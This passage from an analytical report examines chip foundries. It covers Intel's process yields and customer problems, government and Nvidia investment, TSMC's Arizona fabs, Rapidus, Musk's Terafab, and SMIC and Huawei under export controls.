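Intel has tried to become a foundry before. In the 2010s it made chips for Altera and a few smaller firms, then bought Altera and let its foundry business decline. Pat Gelsinger, who became chief executive in 2021, tried again. In 2022 he agreed to buy Tower Semiconductor, an experienced Israeli foundry, for $5.4 billion. Intel dropped the deal in August 2023 because Chinese regulators had not approved it.

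### 10 nm: a large customer and a process that did not work

Assured orders do not guarantee that a process will ramp on schedule, as Intel's 10 nm process showed. Intel originally planned 10 nm chips for about 2016. It shipped a token number in 2018, did not sell them in quantity in laptops until late 2019, and released its main 10 nm server processors in April 2021.

Intel planned to fit 2.7 times as many transistors per square millimetre on its 10 nm process as on its 14 nm process, when a normal generation roughly doubles the number. It did not use EUV, so the finest layers needed four or more exposures each. Intel also introduced cobalt in the finest wires. In April 2018 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that yields were improving more slowly than expected and moved volume production to 2019. TSMC began volume production of its 7 nm process, which was about as dense, in 2018.

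Intel had more than enough demand for 10 nm from its own products, but most of the 10 nm chips it made failed, so it kept its products on 14 nm and ran short of 14 nm capacity in 2018. Its next process, 7 nm, was also delayed. In July 2020 Intel said that 7 nm yield was about a year behind plan, and it later had TSMC make parts of its processors.

In 2021 Intel renamed its processes, and an improved version of 10 nm became Intel 7. Intel still earns a significant part of its revenue from Intel 7 chips made at a fab in Israel. By the time the 10 nm generation became useful, AMD had taken a large share of the processor market with chips made by TSMC.

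### 18A and the trouble with published yields

18A combines two new features, gate-all-around transistors (which Samsung introduced at 3 nm) and backside power. In an ordinary chip, power and signal wires share the layers above the transistors. In 18A the power wires run underneath, which leaves more room for signal wires and reduces the voltage lost. To build this, the fab bonds the finished front of the wafer to a second wafer, grinds away almost all the original silicon and connects the transistors from behind.

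Intel seems to have learned from 10 nm. It first tested backside power on wafers with its older fin-based transistors, so that engineers could tell whether a fault came from the backside power or the new transistors. In September 2024 it also cancelled 20A, the planned first version of the new process, and moved its engineers to 18A.

That month Intel said that 18A had fewer than 0.40 defects per square centimetre. The main processor die of Panther Lake, the first 18A laptop chip, is roughly 115 mm², so the Poisson formula gives a yield of at least 63%. Yet the press reported in August 2025 that only about 5% of Panther Lake chips had met Intel's specifications in late 2024, and about 10% by the middle of 2025. David Zinsner, Intel's chief financial officer, disputed the figures. Analysts at the bank KeyBanc estimated the 18A yield at about 55% at the time.

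Intel's published defect density and the reported 10% yield may measure different things. Defect density leaves out parametric losses (chips that work but miss their speed or power targets), and a foundry can measure it on test chips that are easier to make than a product. If the reports of 10% were right, random defects at the density Intel published could explain only a small part of the loss, and most of it would have come from transistor performance or design faults.

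In October 2025 Zinsner said yields were good enough to supply customers but not to earn normal margins. Fab 52 in Arizona, which makes 18A wafers, was fully operational by then, and volume sales began at the start of 2026. That November Lip-Bu Tan, who had succeeded Gelsinger in March 2025, said the yield had reached about 70%, up from figures he called "horrible" when he took over, according to ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026).

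If the 70% refers to the Panther Lake die and counts only random defects, it implies about 0.31 defects per square centimetre, compared with an estimated 0.5 for Samsung's 2 nm process. At that density, only about five of the 63 AI dies of 814 mm² that fit on a wafer would work. An outside customer with a small chip could probably use 18A now, but a designer of large accelerators would have to rely on spare units or wait for yields to improve.

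Costs have fallen too. Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, notes that factory performance is improving faster than product margins, and that Intel's programmes for outside customers remain unfinished. Intel credits better yields and shorter production times for the smaller foundry loss, according to Hardwareluxx's *Intel blick in den Quartalszahlen positiv in die Zukunft* (2026). Intel's own laptop chips seem to have given its engineers enough wafers to improve 18A, whereas they did not manage similar improvements in the first years of 10 nm.

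### Customers announced, and customers with orders

Intel has announced outside customers for its newest processes several times, and few of the announcements have led to known products.

| Company | Process | Announcement or report | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | 20A | Intel named it as a partner in 2021 | Intel cancelled 20A |
| Microsoft | 18A | Chose 18A for a chip in February 2024 | Press reports named its Maia 2 accelerator; Intel did not confirm them |
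| Broadcom | 18A | Tested the process in 2024 | Press reported disappointing results |
| Amazon | 18A | Agreed on a networking chip in September 2024 | No product known |
| Nvidia | 18A | Tested the process in 2025 | Press reported that it went no further |
| Socionext | 18A-P | Said in August 2026 that it would develop chips | In development |
| Unnamed | 18A-P | Tan announced a signed customer in November 2026 | Size of the order unknown |

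Microsoft and Amazon had both announced their agreements well before July 2025, when Intel told investors in a filing that it had been "unsuccessful to date in securing any significant external foundry customers", according to CRN's *Intel's Earnings Bombshell*. Neither agreement can therefore have involved a large committed volume.

Tan called Intel's November 2026 customer the first for 18A. Intel's technology chief, Pushkar Ranade, then said the customer would use 18A-P, an improved version that accepts 18A designs and entered risk production in June. Stan (2026) points out in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* that Socionext, a Japanese chip designer, had already chosen 18A-P, and that Intel did not explain how the two customers differ. Perhaps Socionext had agreed only to develop chips while the new customer has ordered wafers, but Intel has not said so. Reports have linked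 Apple to 18A-P for Mac processors, but neither company has confirmed this.

### The condition on 14A

14A, the process after 18A, is due to have its first product in 2027 and reach volume production in 2028, according to AktienCheck's *Intel Aktie*. On 24 July 2025, Intel warned in its *Form 10-Q* (2025) that without a significant outside customer it might "pause or discontinue" 14A, the processes after it and several fab projects. The SemiWiki forum thread *Intel Reports Second-Quarter 2025 Financial Results* (hist78, 2025) reproduces the passage. Intel was keeping open the option of having another foundry make its most advanced future products. Even without 14A, it expected to make most of its products on processes up to 18A-P in its own fabs until at least 2030.

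In a memo to staff that day, Tan wrote that Intel had invested "too much, too soon" and that there would be "no more blank checks". He cancelled planned sites in Germany and Poland and slowed construction in Ohio. In remarks quoted in Futurum Group's *Intel Q2 FY 2025 Results Beat on Revenue* (2025), he said that up to 18A, Intel could earn a reasonable return from its own products alone, but that 14A costs so much more that it also needs a meaningful outside customer.

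A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If a process costs $F$ to develop, a wafer sells for $p$, and making it costs $c$ including its share of the fab, the process pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{p - c}$$

wafers. Intel does not publish these figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that a wafer sells for $25,000 and costs $18,000 to make in a full fab. A process that costs $10 billion to develop then needs about 1.4 million wafers, or 24,000 a month for five years. One that costs $14 billion needs 2 million wafers, or 33,000 a month. If Intel's own products use 25,000 wafers a month, they pay for the cheaper process but fall about 8,000 a month short on the dearer one.

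The shortfall grows if Intel builds capacity for outside customers who do not come. If Intel equips a fab for 33,000 wafers a month but runs only its own 25,000, the tool cost per wafer rises from $8,300 to about $11,100, and the profit per wafer falls from $7,000 to about $4,200. Intel then needs 3.3 million wafers to break even. This is why Tan wanted customers to commit before Intel spent money on capacity, as well as before it finished the process.

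A customer has to commit early because fabs take years to build. A fab meant to produce in volume in 2028 has to be under construction by 2025 or 2026, before 14A reaches risk production. The 14A design kit was at version 0.9, close to final, in October 2026. A designer that signed in 2025 would have had to plan a product around an earlier kit and some test chips, without yield data from any product.

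Architecting IT's *Intel Corporation announces Q2 FY2025 financial results* (2025) argued that Intel had the condition backwards, because customers need confidence in 14A before they commit. A participant in the SemiWiki thread similarly asked who would spend hundreds of millions of dollars designing for a process that Intel had officially said it might cancel. The objection has force, but Intel had already tried building capacity before it had customers under Gelsinger, and in the quarter of the warning it wrote off or wrote down $797 million of equipment because it had more capacity than it expected to need.

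Another participant in the thread described an obstacle that better yields would not remove. Every chip designer would benefit from a second supplier, but the one that pays to establish it is worse off than rivals that wait. Suppose that a working alternative to TSMC would be worth $300 million to each of five large designers, through lower prices and a safer supply, and that being the first customer costs $500 million. The five would gain $1.5 billion in total, but none would go first on its own because it would spend more than it gained. The participant concluded that governments should pay.

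### What the US government and Nvidia paid for

On 22 August 2025, four weeks after the warning, the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share. Little of this was new money. About $5.7 billion was grants that Intel had won under the CHIPS Act, the US subsidy programme for chip factories, but had not yet received. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the US military. In exchange for the shares, Intel got the grants sooner and with fewer conditions.

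The agreement also made it more expensive for Intel to separate its foundry from its processor business. If Intel's share of the foundry falls below 51%, the government may buy up to 241 million more Intel shares at $20 each. At the mid-November 2026 closing price of $57.45, the government would have gained about $9 billion at the other shareholders' expense. One of the main reasons customers hesitate to use the foundry is that Intel competes with them, and a separation would end that conflict. By protecting its interest in keeping the fabs under Intel's control, the government made a separation less likely.

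In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel at $23.28 a share. Intel would design server processors to work with Nvidia's accelerators, and PC chips that include Nvidia's graphics. Intel's fabs may make these chips, but they would be Intel products. Nvidia did not promise to have Intel make any of its accelerators. ABC Money reports that Nvidia had sold a quarter of its Intel shares by the end of September 2026.

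In the first year, little of the new cash went into fabs. Intel spent about $7.6 billion on plant and equipment in the first half of 2026, down from $10.7 billion a year earlier. In April 2026 it spent $14.2 billion to buy back the 49% of its Irish fab that it had sold to the investment firm Apollo in 2024. The purchase gave Intel all of the fab's future income but added no capacity. Intel also has to keep its new Arizona fabs above a minimum level of production or pay damages to their owner, a joint venture between Intel and the investor Brookfield.

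Intel raised its largest sum of cash from ordinary investors. It sold $23 billion of new shares in the third quarter of 2026, according to Intel (2026). The government and Nvidia probably helped the sale by making bankruptcy or a break-up look less likely. But Intel's business had also improved, because AI data centres needed more server processors, and we can't tell from the share price how much each factor contributed.

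At about the same time, in the second quarter of 2026, Intel dropped the condition on 14A and committed to finishing the process, with several of its own future products designed for it. Potential outside customers were still evaluating 14A, and Intel said the size and speed of its expansion would depend on committed orders. Apart from Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip complex in Texas, Intel does not appear to have named a significant outside customer for 14A by the end of November.

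Demand for Intel's own processors is a likely explanation. In the second quarter, Intel sold 9% more server chips than a year before, and the average price was 48% higher, mostly because customers bought more expensive models. In the earlier example, if each wafer brings in $10,000 above its cost instead of $7,000, the $14 billion process breaks even at about 23,000 wafers a month, so Intel's own 25,000 are enough. Intel did not explain its decision this way, and it may also have counted on outside customers it could not yet name.

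Intel's foundry wants outside customers, but the boom in server processors means that a large wafer order from one would currently have to compete with Intel's own most profitable products for capacity. Tan acknowledged in October 2026 that Intel could not meet demand for its own chips. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) describes how the company cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Intel told investors in July that it expected industry-wide shortages to continue into 2027.

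Customers are interested in Intel partly because TSMC is also short of capacity. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, said that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were struggling to get enough TSMC capacity for their own server processors, according to Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*. That shortage would explain the November signing at least as well as government support does. Events since August 2025 mostly support Wei's view that government backing matters less to a foundry than technology, manufacturing and customer trust. The money gave Intel time to improve 18A and finish 14A, but neither the government nor Nvidia placed the large wafer orders that Intel had said it needed.

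### EMIB-T, an easier sale

Intel has had a clearer success with packaging. EMIB, short for embedded multi-die interconnect bridge, does the same job as TSMC's CoWoS but without a large interposer. Intel sets small pieces of silicon with very fine wiring into the substrate, under the edges where two chips meet. Signals between neighbouring chips cross through these bridges, and everything else uses the substrate's ordinary wiring. EMIB-T adds through-silicon vias to the bridges, so power can also come straight up through them. This suits the newest HBM, which needs more power and more connections, and makes it easier to adapt a package designed around an interposer.

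The bridges take up very little silicon. If each bridge measures 40 mm² and a package needs 20 of them, one 300 mm wafer supplies about 80 packages. The same wafer holds only about five interposers that are nine times the reticle limit. The substrate is then the harder part to make, because it needs precise cavities for the bridges and must stay flat as it gets larger. Intel says substrates are in short supply across the industry.

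A customer risks much less buying packaging from Intel than buying wafers. It can keep making its processor dies at TSMC, on the transistors it designed them for, and change only the connections and the package. It can also decide later, because packaging capacity is quicker to add than wafer capacity. Intel has used EMIB packaging in its own products since about 2017, although the version with vias is newer.

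On 18 November 2026, the day Tan announced the 18A customer, Intel named Microsoft as the first public customer for its EMIB packaging, for chips used in Azure data centres. Intel had called Amazon a packaging customer as early as 2021, without naming the method. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) describes the Microsoft deal as an expansion of an existing agreement.

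TSMC has treated EMIB-T more as a help than a threat. In July, Wei welcomed it, saying the technology looked good "according to the newspaper" and that he hoped it would take over some of TSMC's packaging load. He was more competitive in October. 聯合新聞網 reported him saying that CoWoS was still customers' first choice, though rivals had attractive offers under some cost conditions.

Packaging accelerators that use TSMC dies earns Intel some revenue, but it adds no wafers to the lines where Intel's engineers are trying to raise yields. Intel's fabs would benefit later if packaging customers went on to order wafers. ABC Money suggests that Microsoft may also be the unnamed 18A-P customer. Intel has not identified the customer, and Apple and Nvidia are among the other companies that have been suggested.

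## Three new sites: TSMC in Arizona, Rapidus in Japan and Terafab in Texas

Intel and Samsung are looking for customers for factories and processes they already have. Three newer projects also have to build their factories. TSMC came to Arizona with a proven process and customers that already bought its chips. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, has state money and a process licensed from IBM, but no large customer. Terafab, Elon Musk's Texas project, has two certain customers, Musk's own companies Tesla and SpaceX, but has to get its process from someone else.

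### Arizona: dates promised and dates met

In May 2020 TSMC announced a fab near Phoenix that would start making 5 nm chips in 2024, at 20,000 wafers a month. The budget was $12 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). In December 2022 TSMC switched that fab to N4, its 4 nm process, added a second fab for 3 nm chips and raised the budget to about $40 billion (TSMC, 2022).

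| Fab | First date given | Later dates | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, N4 | 2024 | 2025 | In volume production since the last quarter of 2024 |
| Second, N3 | 2026 | 2027 or 2028, then the second half of 2027 | Installing tools, due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third, N2 and A16 | End of the decade | | Tools due from September 2027 |
| Fourth | None | | Early site work |
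| Fifth | None | | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 |

The first fab barely met its original date, after TSMC had told investors it would be a year late. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then chairman, blamed the expected delay on a shortage of workers skilled enough to install chipmaking equipment. TSMC sent technicians from Taiwan, a move local building unions opposed. Permits also slowed the work. In January 2025 Wei said that every step needed a permit and that approvals took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Where no rules covered a chip plant, TSMC had to help write them, which Wei said produced 18,000 rules and cost $35 million.

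The second fab was late mostly for commercial reasons. When TSMC postponed it in January 2024, Liu said the choice of technology for an overseas fab was "a decision of customers' demand in that area at that timing" (quoted by TechPowerUp). He also said the timing depended on how much help the US government would give. The government settled the amount in November 2024, with up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans, and NIST, the agency that ran the programme, then listed the second fab for 2028. In January 2026 TSMC brought the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers had pressed for it, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). In October it narrowed the date to the third quarter.

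TSMC finished the structure of the second fab in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that it did not plan to move tools in until the last quarter of 2026. Fitting out a clean room takes months, but the gap also suggests that TSMC built the cheaper part early and delayed the expensive part until customers wanted it. The schedule allows roughly nine months from the first tools to volume production. If the third fab kept the same pace from September 2027, it would start volume production in the middle of 2028, well before TSMC's official target. N2 is a much younger process than N3, though, so it will probably take longer to bring up.

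### What the first Arizona fab produces

TSMC says the first fab's yields match those in Taiwan, and the background notes to City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* call them "comparable". In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business reportedly told a webinar that early yields were about four percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan. Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026), a blog post, gives a yield of about 92% without naming the chip. If the chip were a 100 mm² phone processor, that yield would imply about 0.08 defects per square centimetre, and at that density about half of all 814 mm² AI dies would work. No independent measurement exists, but Apple, AMD and Nvidia have all used the fab, which would be unlikely if its yields were poor.

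This result is better than research on learning would suggest for a plant so far from the engineers who developed its process. The main reason is probably that TSMC's Taiwanese fabs had been making N4 chips for about two years when Arizona started, so the Arizona engineers had to reproduce a process that already worked. TSMC also trained American staff in Taiwan and sent experienced Taiwanese engineers to Phoenix. Repeating this result will be harder if customers want A14 chips made in Arizona soon after production starts in Taiwan.

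Apple expects the site to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) warns that this count is a poor measure of capacity, since small chips take up much less of a wafer than large ones. If every chip were a 100 mm² phone processor and each wafer held 579 good ones, Apple would need about 14,000 wafers a month, or 70% of the capacity TSMC announced in 2020. The true figure is lower, because some of the chips are smaller ones for watches. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said AMD had shipped millions of Arizona-made server processors.

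AI customers still depend on Taiwan despite these new sites. In 2025, Nvidia's Arizona wafers had to be flown there for CoWoS packaging, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*. The flight takes little time compared with the months wafers spend in a fab, but the wafers then join the queue for the same packaging lines that were limiting accelerator output. TSMC began early work on an Arizona packaging plant in 2026, and Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) quotes a TSMC executive who aims to have CoWoS there "before 2029".

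### What it costs to build in the United States

TSMC had a similar experience in the 1990s with WaferTech, a fab it opened in Washington state. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later called his expectation that the fab's costs would match Taiwan's "extremely naive". Operations took four years to settle, and margins on identical products stayed 20% to 25% below Taiwan's, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success*.

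In January 2023 Huang, the chief financial officer, said that buildings and facilities in the United States could cost four to five times as much as in Taiwan. He cited labour, permits, safety rules, inflation and the cost of learning to build there as reasons. Tools cost about the same everywhere. The earlier example was a $20 billion fab with $15 billion of tools. In Arizona, its building would cost $20 billion to $25 billion instead of $5 billion, bringing the total for the fab to between $35 billion and $40 billion.

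The cost of each wafer rises by much less, because a company can write a building off over about 20 years, compared with five for tools. At 30,000 wafer starts a month, the extra $15 billion to $20 billion adds $2,100 to $2,800 to a wafer that costs about $12,300 to make in the same example, or roughly a fifth. Outside estimates are lower. The analysis firm TechInsights put the difference at under 10% in 2025, and Su said that year that AMD paid between 5% and 20% more for chips from Arizona. Huang's multiple was for the first building by a company new to the area, so later ones may be cheaper.

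In October 2026 TSMC said its overseas fabs, including one in Japan, would together lower its gross margin by nearly two percentage points that year, according to the transcript that 张 reproduces. On revenue of about $176 billion, that is roughly $3.5 billion of lost profit. TSMC expects the effect to widen to three or four points as more American fabs ramp up, but it can easily absorb this with its 66% margin. Borecraft reports that the Arizona subsidiary made a profit of NT$16.14 billion (about $500 million) after some $1.25 billion of losses in earlier years.

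American subsidies cover much of the difference. A federal tax credit returns 35% of qualifying spending on a fab if construction starts before the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. If all the spending qualified, the credit would reduce the cost of the $35 billion fab to about $23 billion.

Building in the United States is also slower. The first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. In October 2026, TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, and it plans volume production there in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. TSMC had probably started preparing before the announcement, so the real gap is smaller than these dates suggest.

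### $265 billion and no schedule

TSMC has raised its Arizona pledge four times, from $12 billion to $40 billion in 2022, more than $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. The $265 billion covers ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, and is more than four times TSMC's record worldwide budget for 2026. GeekRadar reports that President Donald Trump put the total at $365 billion at the December groundbreaking, but TSMC told Reuters it was still $265 billion.

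Analysts asked Wei twice in July when TSMC would spend the money. He said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because progress would depend mostly on the market and customer demand. That makes the pledge closer to an option than a commitment. Once all the announced fabs are complete, Arizona should hold about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below, but TSMC has not said when that will be. The tax credit's deadline may help explain why TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab in December 2026, before the second had started production and without a production date for the fifth.

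TSMC is also considering Texas. Its application for a local tax break describes a $22.6 billion site in Brazos County, with construction starting in 2027 and commercial operations in 2031, too late to ease the 2026 shortage. Tom's Hardware notes that the filing doesn't commit TSMC to buying the land. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that TSMC told Texas officials its decision to build there depended on the tax break. By 2031 A14 should have been in volume production for about three years, so a fab that opened with 2 nm would be a generation behind.

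### Rapidus: a fab in search of customers

Japan made about half of the world's chips in the 1980s and now makes less than 10%. Rapidus is the government's attempt to return to the leading edge in one step, with a 2 nm fab in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. Its eight founding shareholders include Toyota, Sony, NTT and SoftBank, according to 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026), but they invested only 7.3 billion yen, about $50 million at the time.

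Almost all the rest has come from the state. In April 2026 the industry ministry approved another $4 billion, bringing its support for research and development to $15 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026). Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) reports that Rapidus has 424.95 billion yen (about $2.7 billion) of capital after a state agency bought more shares in June. Rapidus has estimated that it needs about 5 trillion yen, or $32 billion, to reach mass production, in line with Tom's Hardware's estimate of $25 billion to $35 billion for a 2 nm line with 20,000 wafer starts a month. The ministry has committed about 3 trillion yen and is considering guaranteeing 550 billion yen of loans, according to Alto Adige's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028*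 (2026).

Rapidus's 2 nm process comes from IBM, which showed a 2 nm test chip in 2021 and has trained Rapidus engineers at its research site in New York state. But IBM sold its chip factories in 2015 and has never made 2 nm chips in volume. Rapidus is therefore starting from a laboratory process, while TSMC's Arizona engineers started from one that a sister plant was running every day. Rapidus also has to raise the yield with a staff that has never run a leading-edge fab.

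In July 2025 Rapidus measured working 2 nm transistors on wafers from its pilot line. The next step, due by the summer of 2026, was a functioning memory array of the kind foundries use as test chips. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Rapidus had missed this milestone and was fighting contamination in its clean room. Bloomberg did not specify whether single memory cells failed or only large arrays, which are very different problems. A 256-megabit array has about 1.6 billion transistors, and nearly all of them have to work. TSMC's A14 array of that size was yielding close to 90% about two years before planned volume production. Rapidus had just over a year left before its own planned volume production when the report appeared.

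Rapidus promised mass production in 2027, which it later defined as the second half of the financial year ending in March 2028. CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips* reports that on 3 December 2026 the company kept that date for some chips but delayed others to the following financial year or later. A spokesperson said AI had raised potential customers' requirements and a single design kit could no longer meet them all. Alto Adige, citing Nikkei, reports that the delayed kit is for high-performance chips, which probably include the AI chips that would bring the biggest orders. The first products will be standard chips in limited volumes.

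The explanation may be true, since demanding customers do ask for changes to a design kit. It also suits Rapidus better than the alternative, that its process is not ready for large, fast chips. If the Bloomberg report is right, both explanations are probably true. TSMC also starts new processes with less demanding chips, but it can learn from Apple's phone orders, and Rapidus has no comparable orders.

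Tenstorrent, a designer of AI processors, and Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, have agreed to work with Rapidus. In October 2026 Rapidus added 17 partners, including the design software firm Synopsys, that will help customers design chips but will not buy wafers themselves. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) counted 60 potential customers, none of which had committed to volume.

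Even if these companies all became customers, they might not fill the fab. Suppose one of them sells 100,000 AI chips a year, each with a 430 mm² die. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a wafer gives about 15 good dies, so the customer needs about 560 wafers a month. It would take 36 customers of that size to fill a line with 20,000 wafer starts a month. Better yields would leave more of the fab empty, because at 0.1 defects per square centimetre a wafer gives 86 good dies and the same customer needs fewer than 100 wafers a month.

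Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that many customers are too small to get capacity from TSMC, and the 2026 shortage should have sent them to Rapidus. An executive at one potential customer said they hesitate because a company that left TSMC for Rapidus could not go back if the move failed. TSMC's rationing strengthens this fear because a customer that gives up its place in the queue may wait years to regain it.

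Rapidus's best argument is speed. It plans to process wafers one at a time at every step, where other fabs handle some steps in batches, and says this will cut production time from about 120 days to 50. Engineers who need a finished wafer to test each recipe change could then run seven rounds of experiments a year instead of three. If yield depends more on deliberate experiments than on volume, this could partly make up for a lack of orders. Processing wafers singly also means that some machines handle fewer wafers an hour, so each wafer costs more. Rapidus has not yet shown either effect in commercial production.

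### Terafab: a customer in search of a process

Musk told Tesla's shareholders in November 2025 that the company would probably have to build a gigantic fab, because he saw no other way to get enough chips. NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* reports that he later said either they build Terafab or they will not have the chips. Tesla wants the chips for its Optimus robots and Cybercab taxis, and SpaceX wants them for data centres in orbit.

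Work on Terafab's $16.8 billion first phase began in October 2026 near Anderson, in Grimes County. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) cites data ranking it as the largest non-residential building project to start in the United States that month. Planning documents put the total at $55 billion to $119 billion over as many as four phases. The finished complex would cover 9.3 million square metres and would make masks, process wafers, and package and test chips on one site.

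Terafab has told toolmakers that it wants to process a million wafers a month by 2032, 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic, according to a Nikkei report cited in *1 тераватт вычислительных мощностей и 1 млн кремниевых пластин в месяц* (2026). The memory wafers alone would match Samsung's current DRAM output.

The published budget of $119 billion is far too small for this. At Tom's Hardware's estimate of $25 billion to $35 billion per 20,000 wafer starts, 300,000 logic wafers a month would cost $375 billion to $525 billion. The entire budget would pay for only 70,000 to 95,000 logic wafers a month, with nothing left for memory. Lithography is another obstacle. On the earlier assumption of 12 EUV machines for 30,000 N3 wafers a month, Terafab's logic lines would need 120 machines, two and a half times as many as ASML sold in 2025. The memory lines would need additional machines.

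The targets are also inconsistent. Musk wants Terafab to supply a terawatt of AI computing capacity a year, measured by the power the chips draw. If every wafer yielded 63 working dies that each drew about a kilowatt, 300,000 wafers a month would supply about 230 gigawatts a year. Even doubled to allow for memory, networking and cooling, that is less than half a terawatt. The targets look more like a statement of ambition to toolmakers than a production plan.

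Tesla and SpaceX have never made processors in volume, so Terafab needs a partner with a manufacturing process. Intel has joined the project, and DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk, Samsung kadar bellek üretmek için kolları sıvadı* reports that Terafab plans to use Intel's 14A for logic. Intel does not expect volume production of 14A in its own fabs until 2028, and a second site run by a new organisation would come later. Memory is even harder, because Intel left the DRAM business in 1985. Companies with a modern DRAM process are earning record margins from the memory shortage and have little reason to license it to a newcomer.

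TSMC would be a stronger partner for logic. On its October 2026 call, Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. He said several kinds of cooperation were possible, but TSMC would have to run the fab. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* also reports this. He did not give reasons, but TSMC probably wants to protect what it knows about yield, much of which is in its staff and procedures. In a fab run by Musk's companies, it would have to hand this over to an owner that is also working with Intel. Other customers might also object to having their designs made in a competitor's building.

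Musk rejected the condition. Responding to speculation that TSMC might take over the site, he wrote that his companies would build and operate the fab, though he did not rule out leasing parts of it to TSMC. In November, Nikkei reported that the two sides were renegotiating who would control operations and how much each would invest. They had not reached an agreement by early December. By then, TSMC had filed its plan for Brazos County, one county away from Terafab. The plan would give TSMC a Texas fab on its own terms.

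Even if the talks fail, Musk can show toolmakers and Intel that he has an alternative, and TSMC learns how serious a possible competitor is. A lease would give TSMC a building in Texas that someone else had paid for. Tesla's next chips will come from Samsung and TSMC, and chips from Terafab are unlikely to replace them before the end of the decade.

### The three sites compared

| | TSMC Arizona | Rapidus | Terafab |
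|---|---|---|---|
| Process | N4 in volume, N3 next, both proven in Taiwan | 2 nm from IBM's laboratory, not yet in production | Intel's 14A planned for logic, no known source for memory |
| Customers | Apple, AMD, Nvidia and others | Named partners, no committed volume | Tesla and SpaceX |
| Money | $265 billion pledged by TSMC, without a schedule, plus US grants and tax credits | About 3 trillion yen from the state, out of an estimated 5 trillion needed | $16.8 billion for the first phase, up to $119 billion in planning documents |
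| Announcement to volume | Four and a half years for the first fab, nearly five planned for the second | About five and a half years planned, longer for AI chips | More than six years to the 2032 target |

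## China: SMIC and Huawei, with assured demand and restricted tools

Rapidus still needs a large customer for its fab, and Terafab, which has customers, still needs a process. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, has a working process and customers who would take more advanced chips than it can make. Its most important customer is Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment and designs Ascend, China's best-selling family of home-grown AI accelerators. US rules stop TSMC, Samsung and Intel from making advanced chips for Huawei, so it has to rely on Chinese fabs, which can't buy the best chipmaking tools.

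### Controls that took away tools and supplied a customer

SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the export licence, and no Chinese fab has received an EUV machine. In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to it. In October 2022 the department restricted sales of American tools to Chinese plants that make logic chips at 14 nm or below, and stopped American engineers from supporting those plants. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023. The Dutch controls cover ASML's newer immersion scanners, which sharpen the image by passing 193 nm deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water under the lens.

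The controls have gaps. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American rules six months late or not at all, and that Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. An older ASML immersion scanner that can make 7 nm chips may still go to some SMIC plants. Huawei has also built a network of its own fabs and, they estimate, spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues argue for tighter controls, so they have a reason to stress the gaps, but toolmakers' accounts also show very large sales to China in those years.

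The controls also gave SMIC its best customer, Huawei, which had been one of TSMC's largest customers until late 2020. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* that Huawei was the only customer on TSMC's first EUV process and, with Apple, among the first on 5 nm. If Huawei could still buy from TSMC, it would have as little reason to pay for SMIC's early wafers as Qualcomm has had to return to Samsung.

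### Printing fine lines with coarse light

The pitch of a pattern is the distance from one line to the next. The smallest pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is about

$$p = 2k\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

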